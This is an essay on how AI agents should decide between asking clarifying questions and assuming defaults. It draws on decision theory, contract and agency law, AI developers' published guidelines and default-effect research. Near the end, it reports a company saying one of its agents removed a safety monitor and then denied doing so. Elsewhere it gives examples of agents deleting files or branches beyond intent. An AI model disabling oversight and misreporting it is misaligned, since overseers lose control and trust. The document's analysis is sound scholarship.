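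On a test of ambiguous factual questions, a small model using REVOIR asked less when users could correct a wrong answer, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR did about six points better than an agent that always asked, so extra questions don't guarantee a better result. All the users in these tests were simulated.

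REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss facts that matter only in combination with others. Tang and colleagues describe a task in which an agent plans rides for two vehicles. If the agent knows only the records, learning that each ride has a 25-minute limit doesn't change its best plan. Once it knows the other missing facts, not knowing the limit can make its plan up to 14% worse. An agent that values each question separately at the start would not ask about the limit.

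### Testing the calculation with language models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar rule, in which the agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost and stops when no question is worth its cost. A language model estimated the probabilities of what the user might want and how they might answer. The tasks included guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from a patient's conversation with a doctor, shopping from an incomplete request, and predicting from five earlier choices which of three flights someone would choose.

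Because a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal, the rule kept the model asking about the disease after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped. In 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and question cost, the rule did at least as well as the best simple alternative. The alternatives were asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's confidence passed a set level, letting the model judge for itself, and never asking.

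It did worse when questions were expensive. These are the results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the animal and disease tasks, after subtracting the cost of the questions:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

At the highest cost, the agent would have done better to ask nothing. A correct calculation would have shown this, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The comparison is slightly unfair to the value-of-information rule, because Dong and colleagues chose the best setting for each simple rule after seeing the results. But a developer who knows that users hate interruptions could choose "never ask" without seeing any results.

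### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Multiplying a probability by a loss works when the loss can be quantified. For irreparable harm, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead ask, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, how often an agent must consult someone to remain safe. In each of a long series of situations, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never sees, and the agent's overall chance is the product of all of these. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk 5,000 times therefore has less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

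Their first theorem shows that if the share of situations in which the agent asks falls towards zero, then in the worst case the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. The proof divides the situations into many small groups, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most groups, and the risks from its wrong guesses add up.

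The second theorem shows that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient under stronger assumptions:

- A mentor is always available. The theorem promises only that the agent will become almost as safe as the mentor, so a careless mentor produces a careless agent.
- The agent can learn from similar situations. If it copies what the mentor did in a similar case, the added risk is at most proportional to how different the two cases are.
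- The mentor's behaviour belongs to a family of strategies that the agent knows in advance and that is simple enough to learn from examples. For some families, the situations must also arrive with a degree of randomness.

The agent mostly follows what it has learned. It asks at random from time to time, and whenever the situation differs too much from every case in which it saw the mentor take the action it is considering. As the series gets longer, the extra risk and the share of situations in which it asks both approach zero.

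Questions may become rarer only very slowly. Leaving aside some smaller factors, the limit on the number of questions over T situations grows as T^(5/6) if one number describes each situation, and as T^(41/42) if it takes ten numbers. The second rate is almost as fast as T itself, so an agent that deals with varied situations might keep asking about most of them for a very long time. The guarantee is therefore of little use to someone who books 20 flights a year.

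*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do their job well when some errors are permanent. Without help, such an agent must either risk lasting ruin by trying a new action or risk missing lasting success by avoiding it. A mentor can show it a safe action so that it doesn't have to try the others.

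These results suggest that an agent told to delete stale branches should ask about any branch that differs from those the owner has already ruled on, and should remember the answers so it can eventually ask less.

### When the inputs are unreliable

The break-even rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.1% chance of error on the $400 ticket when the true chance is 10%. It expects to lose $0.40 and doesn't ask, but the true expected loss is $40. Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. At an error rate of 0.25%, a developer would need about 4,000 bookings to see ten mistakes. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where a mistake mattered more. An agent may also give the correct reading of an instruction no probability because it never thought of it.

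Users can't always answer. If a question has a chance r of getting a useful answer, and the agent otherwise makes the same guess as before, the question is worth r × p × L, where p is the chance that the guess is wrong and L is the loss if it is. When users can answer only half the time, the guess must be twice as likely to be wrong to justify asking than if they always answered. A confident but mistaken answer is worse than no answer if it replaces a good guess.

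A question can also create the preference it is meant to reveal. Someone who has never thought about whether to fly on Monday evening or Tuesday morning may form a preference only when they see the two options, and might have formed a different one if the agent had mentioned the hotel bill. The usual proof that information can't make a decision worse, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reproduce, assumes that asking a question doesn't change the value of each action. If the question changes what the user wants, there was no fixed "loss if wrong" to calculate beforehand. Asking may still be right, because it lets the user think about the choice, but the formula can't justify it.

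When an agent applies the rule to one gap at a time, it can overlook how small gaps add up. Suppose a trip has ten gaps, each with a 1.5% chance of a $60 mistake. Each question is worth $0.90, so the agent asks none. The total expected loss is $9, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 14% if they are independent. A single message that lists all ten assumptions and takes $2 of attention to read could easily be worth sending. If each question were worth $1.20, the agent would ask all ten, although the tenth question in a row is surely more annoying than the first. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification.

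A mistake may also harm someone other than the user. In an assistance game, the reward belongs to the user, so harm to other people counts only as far as the user cares about it. An employee may not mind if the agent wastes $400 of the company's money, and a programmer may not notice that the agent has deleted a colleague's branch. The agent should include these losses in L. But asking the user may not help, because the user may not know what the colleague needs and may have no right to decide for them.

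### When a simple rule is enough

When probabilities are unreliable, an agent can decide whether to ask without them. Tang and colleagues value a missing fact by *minimax regret*, the most the agent could lose by not knowing it if it chose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose a checked bag costs $35 in advance and $60 at the airport. Buying an unneeded bag in advance wastes $35, while failing to buy a needed one costs an extra $25. The safest plan is not to buy in advance, which risks losing $25, so a $1 question about baggage is worth asking. However, this measure ignores how likely each possibility is. The question would be worth asking even if only one traveller in a million needed a bag, and an agent that treated every conceivable reading of its instructions this way would ask far too many questions.

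Often a rough idea of the probability is enough. If a wrong guess costs $0.50 to fix, a $1 question isn't worth asking, however uncertain the agent is. If a wrong guess costs $400, the agent should ask unless it has strong evidence that mistakes are very rare. A developer can have the agent fill the gap when a mistake would be trivial and ask before any expensive step that can't be undone. Only the cases in between need a careful estimate of the probability.

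These rules sometimes waste the user's attention, but the waste is limited. Imagine an office that buys 200 non-refundable $400 tickets a year. If the agent's guesses are wrong only 0.1% of the time, asking before every purchase uses $200 worth of attention to prevent $80 in expected losses, so the office is $120 worse off. If the guesses are actually wrong 2% of the time, but the agent believes the figure is 0.1% and doesn't ask, the office saves $200 worth of attention and can expect to lose $1,600 on tickets.

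Horvitz notes that designers and users can set thresholds directly, without calculating expected values, but that any threshold implies an assumption about costs. A developer can check a rule by working out what it implies a question costs. Suppose an agent asks only when it is less than 95% sure. If a wrong guess would waste a $400 ticket, the rule implies that a question costs $20 of the user's attention, which is 5% of $400. If the mistake would cost $10 to fix, the same rule implies that a question costs 50 cents.

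## Written rules for filling gaps, in law and in AI developers' guidelines

Courts have long had to decide what the parties to a contract owe each other when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. Asking the parties is little use by then, since each will give the answer that suits it. Contract law therefore has *default rules*, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. It also has a few *immutable* rules that a contract can't override, such as the duty of good faith in American commercial law.

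### Terms people want and terms that make them speak

One kind of default, the *majoritarian default*, is the term most parties would have agreed to if they had discussed the matter. It saves most parties the trouble of writing the term down, and the rest can still write something different.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that it is sometimes wrong for the law to fill a gap with the term the parties would have wanted. Some gaps exist because a detail isn't worth negotiating, but others exist because one party knows something the other doesn't and gains by keeping quiet. For the second kind, they proposed a *penalty default*, a term unwelcome enough to make the better-informed party reveal what it knows and ask for a different one.

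Ayres and Gertner's clearest example concerns sales of goods. If a buyer and seller leave out the price, an American court can supply a reasonable one. If they leave out the quantity, the court generally won't enforce the deal, so the default quantity is in effect zero, which almost no one making a contract would want. Ayres and Gertner argue that courts treat the two terms differently because they can look up a market price but would struggle to work out how many tons the buyer wanted, which the parties can easily write down.

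A developer can build the same kind of default into an agent. If the harness blocks all payments until the user sets a spending limit, the default budget is zero. A zero budget won't buy a flight to Boston, so a user who asks for one will set a limit.

Ayres and Gertner also separate *tailored* defaults, which fit what the particular parties would have wanted, from *untailored* ones, which are the same for everybody. An agent that assumes a checked bag for long trips and none for short ones is tailoring its default. Tailoring takes courts a lot of work because they have to reconstruct the parties' circumstances afterwards. An agent with access to the user's calendar can do it easily, though it may misread what it finds.

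### Hadley v. Baxendale

The standard example of a penalty default is Hadley v. Baxendale, an English case from 1854. The crankshaft of a steam mill in Gloucester broke, and the Hadleys, who ran the mill, needed to send it to Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. They paid the carrier Pickford & Co., where Baxendale was a partner, to deliver it. The carrier's neglect delayed the shaft by several days, which kept the mill idle longer. The Hadleys sued for their lost profits and won before a jury, but the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial.

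The court held that someone who breaks a contract owes two kinds of loss: those that arise naturally from the breach, and those that both sides could reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract. A miller might well own a spare shaft, so the carrier had no particular reason to expect that a delay would stop the mill. (The printed report of the case does mention the Hadleys' servant telling the carrier's clerk that the mill had stopped. The judges decided the case as if this hadn't happened.)

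A hypothetical example shows why this rule might make people speak up. Suppose a carrier handles 100 such shipments, each for a different shipper and each with a 10% chance of arriving late. A delay would cost 90 of the shippers £5 each and the other ten £200 each. For an extra £6, the carrier can guarantee that a shipment arrives on time. That guarantee is a waste for the 90, whose expected loss is 50 pence each, but worthwhile for the ten, whose expected loss is £20 each.

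If the carrier owed every loss in full, the ten shippers with £200 at stake would have a reason to keep quiet. The carrier couldn't tell them from the others, so it would add the average expected loss, £2.45, to everyone's price. A shipper who disclosed the £200 would pay £6 instead. Nobody would speak up or get special handling, and the expected cost of delays would be £245.

Under the rule in *Hadley*, the carrier adds only 50 pence, and a shipper who has £200 at stake and says nothing bears nearly all of the loss. That shipper does better to explain the situation and pay the £6. The total falls to £105 (£45 in expected delays for the 90 and £60 for special handling), plus the cost of ten conversations.

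Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell (1991), in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*, consider the effort those conversations take. Under full liability, the 90 ordinary shippers would want to identify themselves to avoid paying for the others' risks, whereas under *Hadley* only the ten need to speak. If unusual customers are rare, it takes less effort for them to identify themselves. The same reasoning favours "no bag" as the default on short trips, if the few travellers who need a bag know they have to mention it.

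### Two objections

Eric Posner's *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) argues that penalty defaults exist in theory but not in actual law, and that the usual examples have other explanations. In the figures above, the *Hadley* rule gives 90 out of 100 shippers the term they want, so it could simply be a majoritarian default that happens to be hard on the other ten.

Ayres replied the same year in *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*. The quantity rule seems to be the stronger example for Ayres's side, because almost no buyer or seller would choose a quantity of zero. The possible objection that a court which refuses to enforce a contract hasn't filled its gap at all is largely about what to call a refusal. Whatever it is called, developers can have an agent refuse to act, and this does get users to supply the missing detail.

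In *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (2009), Omri Ben-Shahar objects that both kinds of default assume some term would make the parties better off in total, but for some gaps no such term exists. If a seller values a painting at $60 and a buyer values it at $100, any price in between leaves them $40 better off in total, and the price only decides how they split that gain. Asking what most parties would have wanted doesn't settle the price, because every seller wants $100 and every buyer wants $60. Ben-Shahar proposes filling such gaps with the term that these parties would probably have reached, given their bargaining power. This does settle the price, but it gives more to whoever was already stronger.

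A user's agent usually avoids this problem with prices because it works only for the user and should get the lowest fare it can. The problem returns when the agent has more than one interest to serve, as when only one of two equally good flights earns the booking site a commission. The choice then mostly determines who gets that money, and considering what the typical user would want doesn't settle which flight to choose unless someone has already decided that only the user's interest counts.

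### The authority of a human agent

The law requires a human agent to be loyal to the *principal*, the person they act for, and forbids them to take a secret commission. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow, also sets out how an agent should read an incomplete instruction.

Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct state or imply, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives when acting. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, taking account of the context and the duty of loyalty. A human assistant told "Book me a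 flight to Boston" can therefore pay for an ordinary ticket without a separate instruction, because booking a flight requires payment.

The official commentary adds that the more serious an act's consequences for the principal, the less readily an agent can assume that a general instruction covers it. For example, authority to run someone's shop does not by itself include authority to mortgage the building.

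An agent can reasonably misunderstand an instruction, and in *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872) the person who wrote the unclear instruction bore the consequences. A merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and told them that 50 tons more or less didn't matter. The agents could get only about 400 tons within the price limit and shipped that, but the merchant refused it. The House of Lords held that he had to take the sugar because his order was ambiguous and the agents had followed a reasonable interpretation in good faith.

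That protection weakens when the agent could have asked. In *European Asian Bank v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the English judge Robert Goff said that an agent given an obviously ambiguous instruction may need to have it clarified before acting if time permits, especially given modern communications. Under the Institute's earlier *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an agent who has no reason to notice an ambiguity may act on a reasonable reading, but one who should notice it has authority only to do what the principal actually intended. In an emergency, when something unforeseen happens and the agent can't reach the principal, the agent may instead do what seems necessary to prevent a substantial loss.

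These rules put the loss from a wrong guess on whoever was better placed to prevent it. An agent who exceeds their authority is liable to the principal for the resulting loss. The principal isn't bound by the deal unless the principal gave the other side reason to believe the agent had authority, or accepts the deal afterwards. If the principal isn't bound, the other side can usually claim against the agent.

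None of this transfers directly to software. The commentary to the 2006 *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. A program can't owe damages, so when it buys the wrong ticket, the loss usually falls on the user, unless the developer or the airline agrees to bear it. The program therefore lacks the financial reason to ask that the law gives a human assistant, and it asks only if its developer has trained or programmed it to.

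### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

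The revision adds a section on context, such as memories and earlier conversations. Where something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically but checks first when a payee's bank details have changed. Under the same section, a request made in one situation is not a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, an agent shouldn't assume that a user who took one trip with only hand luggage always wants to travel that way. A preference that the model has inferred can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.

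The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, which is a majoritarian default, and to avoid trivial questions. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess where it can, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". When it works as an agent, it should also try to minimise any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. If the user may have made a slip, such as leaving out the word "not", the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences.

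For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a *scope of autonomy* that the user and the model both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much money, time and data access it may use, and when it must stop for clarification or approval. It can be part of the product's design, or the agent can propose one, as in the London trip with its $4,000 budget. The agent must ask for a wider scope before going outside the current one, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

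OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow, because users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. A scope should settle the most consequential uncertainties at the start and leave the small ones to the agent, which is close to what the value-of-information calculation implies.

Within the scope, the agent should keep side effects small and prefer steps it can easily reverse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. A good reply offers to show the list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user explicitly asked for deletion, so there is almost no gap in the goal. The agent is protecting the user from its own mistakes about which emails are promotional.

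The 2025 version also has a shorter example of a misunderstood task, in which the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI tells the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. If the model is still uncertain, it should choose something acceptable across the plausible readings. Moving the files into a folder called "Old desktop" would suit a user who wanted a tidy screen and only mildly inconvenience one who wanted the files gone. The 2026 revision replaced the list of risks that contained this example with one organised by whether the risk comes from third parties, the model itself, or harmful instructions.

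The Model Spec ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a *root* rule, which makes it resemble an immutable rule in contract law. A user can explicitly override a *user-level* rule, and context alone can override a *guideline*. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the move but also reports an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already authorise. A person who tells an agent to buy whatever it needs has accepted those purchases under either version. The remaining worry is that a user may waive the rule without picturing what the agent might do.

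### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on procedure and more on the model's judgment. It asks Claude to read instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to the goals behind a request and the user's unstated standards. An agent would read the Boston request too literally if it booked a flight landing ten minutes before the meeting, and too liberally if it also booked a hotel and moved the user's Wednesday appointments.

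Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should look for ways to avoid stopping for a person on long tasks, because waiting can waste a lot of time. It can find a way to ask someone its question and continue with other work in the meantime, or it can make a choice itself, state the assumption behind it, and keep it easy to reverse.

Anthropic asks for special caution with destructive actions because mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone, and it says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. This fits the break-even rule, since the possible loss is then at its largest and the question is still useful. It is harder to reconcile with the finding by Gulati and colleagues that answers about goals lose most of their value early in a task. An agent that waits until the payment page to ask which day the user wants to travel has already spent its effort on the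 wrong flights. A pause just before the action works better for getting consent to a final step than for getting information that should have shaped the whole plan.

The constitution also covers some prohibitions that nobody wrote down. Claude should not take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have forbidden *or would forbid if asked*. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. This rule resembles the reasonable-belief test in agency law. It would stop an agent from force-deleting a protected branch that the user forgot to mention, but only if the agent suspected that someone would object.

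### The rules on the Boston flight

None of these texts discusses the Boston request, but each points to an answer about the bag and the payment:

| Rule | Checked bag | Paying for a $400 non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian default | Choose what most similar travellers want | Pay, if most people who write "book" want that |
| Penalty default | Choose something the user will want to correct | Don't pay until the user sets a limit |
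| Agency law | Choose what this user seems to want | Pay if the fare is ordinary; ask if there is obvious doubt and the user is reachable |
| OpenAI | Make a reasonable assumption and state it | Agree on a budget and scope first |
| Anthropic | Infer it from the trip and keep the choice visible | Pause first if there is real doubt, since nobody can undo the purchase |

Most of the rules lead the agent to guess from context about the bag, but they differ more about payment. Agency law is the most permissive, because the word "book" gives authority to buy and a human assistant who guesses unreasonably can be made to pay. The developers' rules put more weight on checking first, which makes sense when the agent has no money of its own to lose.

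Unlike the other rules, the penalty default works only if the user knows about the gap. The Hadleys could have protected themselves by telling the carrier what a delay would cost, but only if they knew the law required it. A business that ships goods every week learns this, but someone who books two flights a year has no reason to know that an agent treats silence about luggage as "no bag", and will learn it only at the airport. That default punishes the user without getting any information from them. Few users will correct it by chance, because people often keep the default they are given. Blocking payment until the user sets a limit avoids the problem by turning the penalty default into a clarifying question, so the user learns of the gap while there is still time to fill it.

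It also matters who has the information. The user knows whether they have a suitcase, but the agent has read in the fare conditions that the ticket is non-refundable. A rule meant to make the better-informed side share what it knows should therefore hold the agent's side responsible when the agent doesn't mention refund restrictions, for instance by having the developer reimburse the user.

All of these rules describe what should happen. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the revision, the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. Only records of use can show how often Claude stops to ask. A court can make a careless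 human agent pay damages afterwards, but a developer who publishes a rule for a model has to train the model to follow it and then test whether it does.

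## Experiments on how defaults change what people choose

An agent's wrong guesses would do little harm if users always changed the ones they disliked. Psychologists and economists have studied how often people change a preset option, or default. They offer two groups the same choice, preset a different option for each, and compare what the groups choose. People usually choose an option more often when it is the default, which researchers call the *default effect*.

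### Organ donation

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% agreed. When there was no default and everyone had to choose, 79% agreed. Overriding the default took one click, so effort explains little of the gap.

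The share of people who said yes was almost the same with a preset "yes" as with a direct question, but 37 points lower with a preset "no". If the groups were alike, nearly half of the people who would have said yes to a direct question left the preset "no" in place. These figures are rough because the choice was hypothetical and each group had only about 50 people.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as donors in countries where they had to register, compared with 86% to nearly 100% in countries where the law presumed consent unless they objected. The Netherlands had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but the rate didn't change.

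The number of organs donated differed far less. After allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16%. Families can object, and hospitals may not act on the default. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of these policies, treats presumed consent as one factor among many. With an AI agent, there may be nobody to step in before the default takes effect. For example, if the agent assumes "no bag" and buys the ticket, the traveller has no bag allowance.

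### Retirement saving

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied real choices by employees at a large American company about whether to put part of their pay into a 401(k), a retirement account with tax advantages. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. From then on, the company enrolled all new employees unless they refused, and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. These new employees could change the rate or the fund at any time.

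Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it:

| | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Average contribution among participants | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |
| Participants contributing exactly 3% | 11% | 76% |
| All employees with both the 3% rate and the preset fund | 1% | 61% |

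The first three rows compare the groups when each had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. The company had also shortened the waiting period for joining the plan, but Madrian and Shea found that this made almost no difference.

Participation more than doubled, but saving grew much less. Average saving across all employees, calculated by multiplying the participation rate by participants' average contribution, rose from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. The preset rate helped people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but it also held back some who would have joined anyway. Assuming that every additional participant stayed at the preset 3%, Madrian and Shea calculated that at least another 12% of the new employees were contributing 3% when they would otherwise have chosen a different rate. That is about a third of those who would have joined anyway. Most employees who signed up for themselves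 chose 6% or more.

The lowest-paid employees were the most likely to keep both preset values. Among those earning less than $20,000 a year, 74% kept both, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. If the same holds for agents, the users whom a wrong guess would hurt most may also be the least likely to correct it.

In *For Better or for Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) found that half of the participants in savings plans with automatic enrolment still had both the preset contribution rate and the preset fund after three years. On average, the low rate and cautious fund roughly cancelled out the gain in savings from higher participation.

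### How the effect on saving shrinks

People who have to sign up for a retirement plan often do so eventually. The NBER overview *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* includes a comparison in which about 95% of automatically enrolled workers were in the plan by their second month. Among workers hired before automatic enrolment, about 55% were in the plan in their second month and 80% by their twentieth.

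Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, estimated how much of the effect lasts. They studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both, and compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as early research had done, suggested that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income, but the fuller estimate was 0.6%.

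Part of the difference came from employees without automatic enrolment, who raised their own contributions over time. Many employees also rejected the automatic increases. In a larger set of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. The rest came from people changing jobs. Some left before they had earned the right to their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. Nine companies is a small sample, though Choi and colleagues cite larger datasets with similar withdrawals.

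The slow catching up has a counterpart in a flight booking, though job changes and withdrawals have no obvious one. It makes the comparison worse for agents, because an employee who starts with the wrong savings rate can correct it next month and lose only a little, while a traveller with the wrong non-refundable ticket may be unable to correct the mistake.

### The average effect and its range

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. The average difference between the groups was 0.68 times the typical spread of responses within them (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies where people either accepted or refused an option, making it the default raised acceptance by an average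 of 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were clearly positive, ten were too small or uncertain to tell apart from zero, and two were clearly negative, meaning that people chose the option less often when it was preset. Defaults had larger effects on purchases than on other choices, and smaller effects on choices about the environment. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) cites the null and negative results against earlier claims that default effects are "powerful and law-like". "Powerful" still seems fair for the average effect, but the variation is a good reason to drop "law-like". A developer can't assume that a preset baggage option will shift choices by 27 points, or even in the expected direction.

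### Why people keep a preset option

Researchers usually give three explanations:

- **Endorsement:** People take the preset option as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- **Endowment:** People treat the preset option as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.
- **Ease:** Keeping the preset option takes less effort than changing it.

How an agent should help users correct its guesses depends on why they keep them. If users keep a guess because changing it is tedious, a one-click correction would help. If they keep it because they think the agent knows best, easier correction would do little, and the agent would have to explain that it was guessing.

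The evidence on why people keep defaults is weak. Most of the original studies didn't measure this, so Jachimowicz and colleagues trained two people to read how each study had worked and rate how strongly it probably triggered each mechanism. Studies with higher ratings for endorsement or endowment had larger effects, while ratings for ease weren't significantly related to effect size. But the raters agreed only moderately about endorsement and ease, and the result for endowment became uncertain under a stricter statistical check. Even after accounting for these ratings and the features of each study, they estimated that 92% of the remaining variation in effect size reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

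The result for ease is the least convincing, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments sometimes change how hard it is, as in Chile, where people could once refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards but later needed a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covers many ways of making choices easier or harder, reports the largest average effect for changes in effort (0.52, compared with 0.28 overall). Effort probably matters more than Jachimowicz and colleagues could detect.

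### Publication bias

Journals tend to publish striking results, and researchers often don't write up failures, so the average effect in published studies may be too high. Critics have made this point especially strongly about *nudges*, which change how people encounter a choice but leave all the options open. Defaults are nudges, as are reminders, simpler letters and telling people what their neighbours do.

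In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 nudge effects and reported an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), using a method that averages several statistical models of publication bias. The original analysis grouped defaults under "structure", according to *How well do nudges work*, a summary of that analysis.

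| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, using each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The structure group, which includes nudges other than defaults, has a corrected estimate of 0.12, with a range of 0.00 to 0.43. The data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a positive one. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the data fit a positive effect about three times better than zero. These results support defaults much less strongly than d = 0.68 does, but they aren't evidence that defaults don't work.

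Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the correction. About 91% of the published effects are positive, but the corrected models assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies many unpublished negative effects. The data are also consistent with most nudges doing little, a few doing a lot, and hardly any backfiring. In Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges with positive true effects average 0.26. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that an average over such different interventions means little, with or without the correction.

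Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found averages near zero after correcting the same data, but named defaults as an exception, citing only the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Their paper therefore adds no independent support for the exception. Both papers used trim and fill, a method that estimates which results are missing. It cut the average for all nudges from 0.43 to 0.08 but raised the average for defaults alone from 0.68 to 0.80, because the missing studies seemed to have large effects. Research on defaults may therefore suffer less from publication bias than research on other nudges, although Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary so much.

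More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses covering about 30 million participants. The average nudge effect was small and positive, but indistinguishable from zero after correction. This analysis also covers nudges in general, not just defaults.

A complete record of government trials avoids the problem of missing studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of all the trials by two American government "nudge units" and analysed 126 of them, covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in published academic studies. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication.

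The 1.4-point figure doesn't measure the effect of defaults, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that defaults are weak. DellaVigna and Linos explain in their 2020 working paper that they left out the only trial that changed a default, and that the units could rarely change defaults anyway. The units' trials mostly tested letters, emails and reminders. The warning about published averages still applies to defaults. The true average effect of a default is probably smaller than 0.68, but the large shifts in actual retirement plans make an effect near zero hard to believe.

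### Making people choose

An organisation can also set no default and require an answer. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied this in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009). A company had required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. When it replaced paper forms with a telephone system, it dropped the requirement, and employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan. Three months after being hired, 69% of employees who had to answer were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who didn't have to.

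Nobody had preset "yes", so the 28-point difference suggests that many employees in the second group would have joined if the company had asked. Their silence mostly meant they hadn't got round to joining. A clarifying question is good at filling this sort of gap.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, requiring a choice works best when people want different things and tend to put decisions off. A default works better when people want similar things or know too little to choose well. For the Boston trip, this favours asking whether the user wants to leave on Monday evening or Tuesday morning, and filling in the technical fare class without asking.

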